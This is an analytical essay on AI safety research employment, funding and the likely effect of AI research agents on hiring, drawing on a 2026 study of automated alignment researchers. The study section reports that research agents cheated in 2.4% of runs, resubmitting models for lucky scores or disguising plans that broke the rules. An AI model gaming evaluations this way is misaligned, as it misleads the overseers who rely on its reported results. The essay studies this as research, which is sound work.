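AI safety research is a small field with fast-growing funding, and AI agents can already do part of its work. The earlier cases suggest the field could keep hiring while agents take over much of beginners' experimental work. Whether the field employs more people than it would have without agents depends mostly on funders, AI companies and the supply of experienced researchers.

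### The workforce and its funders

In September 2025, about 620 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety at 68 organisations. Another 489 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects at 45 organisations. These figures are estimates based on the websites of organisations found through web searches. A similar estimate put the technical workforce at about 300 in 2022, though some of the apparent growth may come from finding more organisations.

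The true number is probably higher. The count includes only 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, and it leaves out many academics who study AI safety without calling it that. It also lists ten technical staff at one research centre, but a researcher there says the centre has about 18.

Researchers are only part of the AI safety workforce. A specialist job board listed 3,654 AI safety and security vacancies between March 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 43% required skills in research, 24% in policy, 21% in software engineering and 19% in information security. Many required more than one. At the big AI companies, information security was the most common requirement.

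AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and governments pay for some others, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of the rest of the field depends on philanthropy. The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
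| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The totals are about $570 million and $1.85 billion. They count some money twice because funders give to each other, and many of the 2026 figures are plans or estimates. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public database listed only about $287 million in grants for the year from the two funds that Manifund tracks, although it left out at least $240 million in other announced grants. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Philanthropic funding has clearly grown, but it may not have tripled.

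### One project in six tasks

A typical project might test whether extra training can stop a chatbot from agreeing with its users' mistakes, a fault called sycophancy. The table gives a hypothetical breakdown of one person's twenty weeks on this project.

| Task | What it involves | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that this fault matters more than others, and what would count as fixing it | 2 |
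| Building the experiment | Writing test questions and training code | 6 |
| Running it | Training versions of the model and dealing with crashes | 4 |
| Labelling outputs | Marking which answers give in to the user | 2 |
| Interpreting results | Working out whether the model improved or only learned to pass the test | 4 |
| Persuading a developer to act | Showing that the fix works in a real product without damaging it | 2 |

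Building, running and labelling take up twelve of the twenty weeks. They are also the tasks that agents do best, because a program can often check whether code runs or whether an answer matches a rule.

### The August 2026 study of automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten faults out of smaller models.

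| Target failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false |
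| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on test questions.

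Each method was scored on how far it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged across the tests. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

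Anthropic cautions that this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. It sees the result more as evidence for having Claude find promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agents' lead was luck, because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The scoring also penalized first attempts heavily. It used a geometric mean, so a method that closed 81% of the gap on one test and 49% on another scored 63%, but a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero regardless of its other results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Someone who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

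One of Anthropic's comparisons, on deception, makes the difference between agents and human researchers look especially large because it compares the average of the agents' best results from several runs (85% of the gap closed) with the average of six people's proposals (20%). The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The study provides little evidence about choosing problems, because people picked the ten failures, selected and validated the tests, and decided what counted as damage to a model's abilities. In a further experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own starting point. But that experiment covered only how to fix a known fault, and the agents began every run by reading research that people had already published. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is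 too new or too rare to have a test.

Five agents running the search for 48 hours cost about $960, at roughly $4 an hour each for use of the AI model. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The agents' total excludes the cost of the graphics processors and of the people who built the tests. A laboratory could respond to the lower cost by employing fewer people or by studying more failures. The study did not measure employment, so it gives no evidence about which a laboratory would choose.

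### Whether bigger budgets will keep people employed

Suppose agents removed 90% of the labour in building, running and labelling, at negligible cost. The twenty-week project would then take 9.2 weeks of human work, a reduction of 54%. If labour was two thirds of the original cost, the project would cost 36% less. Keeping everyone employed would take 2.2 times as many projects and 39% more spending, so the elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.7.

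Spending has already risen by more than that. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. But its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* attributes the increase to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon, not to cheaper research, so the growth is not evidence that demand is elastic.

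If a field's budget doubled for reasons unrelated to agents and nothing else changed, the field could employ twice as many people. With the agents in this example, the doubled budget would employ only 44% more people, because a larger share of it would go on computing and other costs.

There are good reasons to expect more safety work as AI improves. Each new ability can bring new ways to fail, and old tests stop being informative once models pass them easily. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make experiments slower and more expensive. Rare failures also happen more often as use grows. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about once a day in a product with a million daily conversations, and about a thousand times a day in one with a billion.

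Researchers also have a backlog of ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study of automated research, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. If that is true across the field, agents could open up questions that nobody has had time to study, as cheap sequencing did in genomics. These researchers are promoting automation, but their claim fits the amount of money now on offer. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, invites founders to apply for between $200,000 and more than $200 million to start new safety organisations.

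Funding may still not lead to much hiring. If one person cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, $1.85 billion would pay for about 6,200 people for a year, more than five times the number in the 2025 count. The field could not recruit and supervise that many in a year, so some of the money will probably go on computing or buildings, or be spent in later years. One large contribution cannot pay salaries because it consists of computing. Nvidia promised it in October for research on the safety and security of AI agents in the UK, and values it at $250 million over five years.

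Philanthropic budgets are also concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the money expected in 2026, so a change in its strategy could outweigh any effect of agents on jobs. Small projects struggle to find money despite the boom. A grant round run by grantmaking.ai, part of Manifund, received 581 applications in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the available $1 million paid for 33.

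AI companies have different priorities. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argues that they invest very little in safety roles compared with what they spend on making AI more powerful. Her figures are rough, and the boundary between safety work and ordinary engineering is unclear. But a company racing to release models has an obvious reason to use cheaper safety research to finish its checks sooner instead of doing more of them. In that case, its demand for safety research would be inelastic.

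### Execution work and the 2026 vacancies

MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Most of the demand for technical researchers was for "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research. But organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years.

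The interviews suggest why junior staff would be affected first. Senior engineers could recognize and correct an agent's bad program design, but junior engineers often accepted the output, and somebody later had to rewrite it. An agent therefore saves more time for employees who already have the skill it partly replaces. The Whitehead Institute's sequencing technicians went through a similar change when jobs that required programming replaced routine bench work.

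Vacancies in 2026 are consistent with this expectation but are only weak evidence for it. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and a single day's vacancies cannot show whether the share of junior roles has fallen.

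Employers would prefer experienced people even without AI agents. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers most wanted people who could own and lead work independently. MATS Research attributes this preference mainly to a shortage of senior staff to supervise beginners. This shortage predates capable agents, so the lack of junior vacancies is weak evidence that agents have displaced junior staff.

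Some organisations are growing. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, said in January that more than $30 million in new commitments would fund a significant expansion of its research (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). BlueDot Impact, which trains people and makes grants, grew from six staff to twenty in six months and plans to reach about fifty within a year. These examples show that some organisations can turn money into jobs quickly, and they are evidence against the idea that agents have already stopped the field from hiring. However, nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 headcount, so the field's overall growth in 2026 is unknown.

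Other organisations had money or work but did not hire. Some larger ones told MATS Research that internal headcount limits kept them from growing, although they had the capacity. Employers can also take months to fill a post, even with hundreds of applicants, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. One organisation received 670 applications for a single role. An organisation with more work than staff might therefore use agents for the extra work before it dismissed anyone, and the effect would be fewer advertised vacancies.

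### When evaluation or adoption sets the pace

The agents in the August study produced 1,601 methods. Reading them at an hour each would take one person about 40 working weeks. Chen and colleagues gave most of the checking to other AI systems, which read the code before each experiment and searched the records for cheating afterwards. They found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some had disguised a plan that broke the rules.

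Automated research is easier to check when a public test already defines success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard for people to supervise. Automated research on such tasks could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The paper sets aside the possibility of AI sabotage, so its argument applies even to agents that are trying to help.

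For these tasks, faster experiments would produce more results that somebody has to judge. A weak safety test doesn't become more trustworthy when agents run it a thousand times, just as a drug screen that poorly predicts which compounds will help patients doesn't improve with more use. If people remain the best judges, employers should want more of them. But undetected errors could also reduce employment, because a company that wrongly believed it had solved a problem would see no reason to keep paying people to work on it.

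The adoption of research by AI companies is a separate limit. MATS Research found that research and implementation are distinct roles at the leading AI companies. Researchers test ideas, and engineers then build them into products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Implementation requires experience with the company's own systems, so companies mostly fill these roles from their existing engineering staff. An outside organisation could double its research output without creating any implementation jobs.

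Agents have begun to shorten this step too. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to correct the ten failures in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution scored 65% on a simulated audit covering only those failures, compared with 72% for the released model. A product has to behave well in many other ways, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Someone still has to decide whether to trust the fix in a product, and companies give that kind of work to experienced staff.

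### The supply of experienced researchers

AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026. If technical employment in the field kept growing by 21% a year, its average rate since 2010, the 620 jobs counted in 2025 would increase by only about 130. This comparison exaggerates the competition, because the count misses many employers and some fellows already have jobs or will replace people who leave. Even so, newcomers far outnumber the jobs where someone could supervise them.

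Automating beginners' work could worsen the shortage of supervisors. Suppose a field has 150 senior researchers who each supervise two juniors. Each year, a fifth of the juniors become senior and 15 seniors retire or leave. The field gains 60 seniors and loses 15, for a net gain of 45. If agents mean that each senior needs only one junior, the field gains 30 seniors and still loses 15, so halving the number of juniors cuts the net gain by two thirds, to 15.

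The opposite could happen if agents free senior researchers from enough of their own experiments to supervise more people. MATS Research says the quality of mentoring falls when one person takes on too many juniors, so an extra day a week for mentoring would help. But it is doubtful that seniors would use the day that way while organisations are mainly hiring people who need little supervision. The evidence on beginners in other sciences does not settle the question.

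Short deadlines weaken the incentive to train people. An organisation that expects AI to do most research by 2029 gains little from training a student who will become independent in 2031, and may prefer to hire an experienced engineer from another field. If every organisation makes that choice and the forecast is wrong, the field will be short of senior researchers in the 2030s.

Funders are making both kinds of investment. BlueDot Impact offers up to $200,000 to people who move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and in September it took over Coefficient Giving's career-change programme. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from advanced technology, has paused its doctoral fellowship to reassess it and is not accepting applications this autumn.
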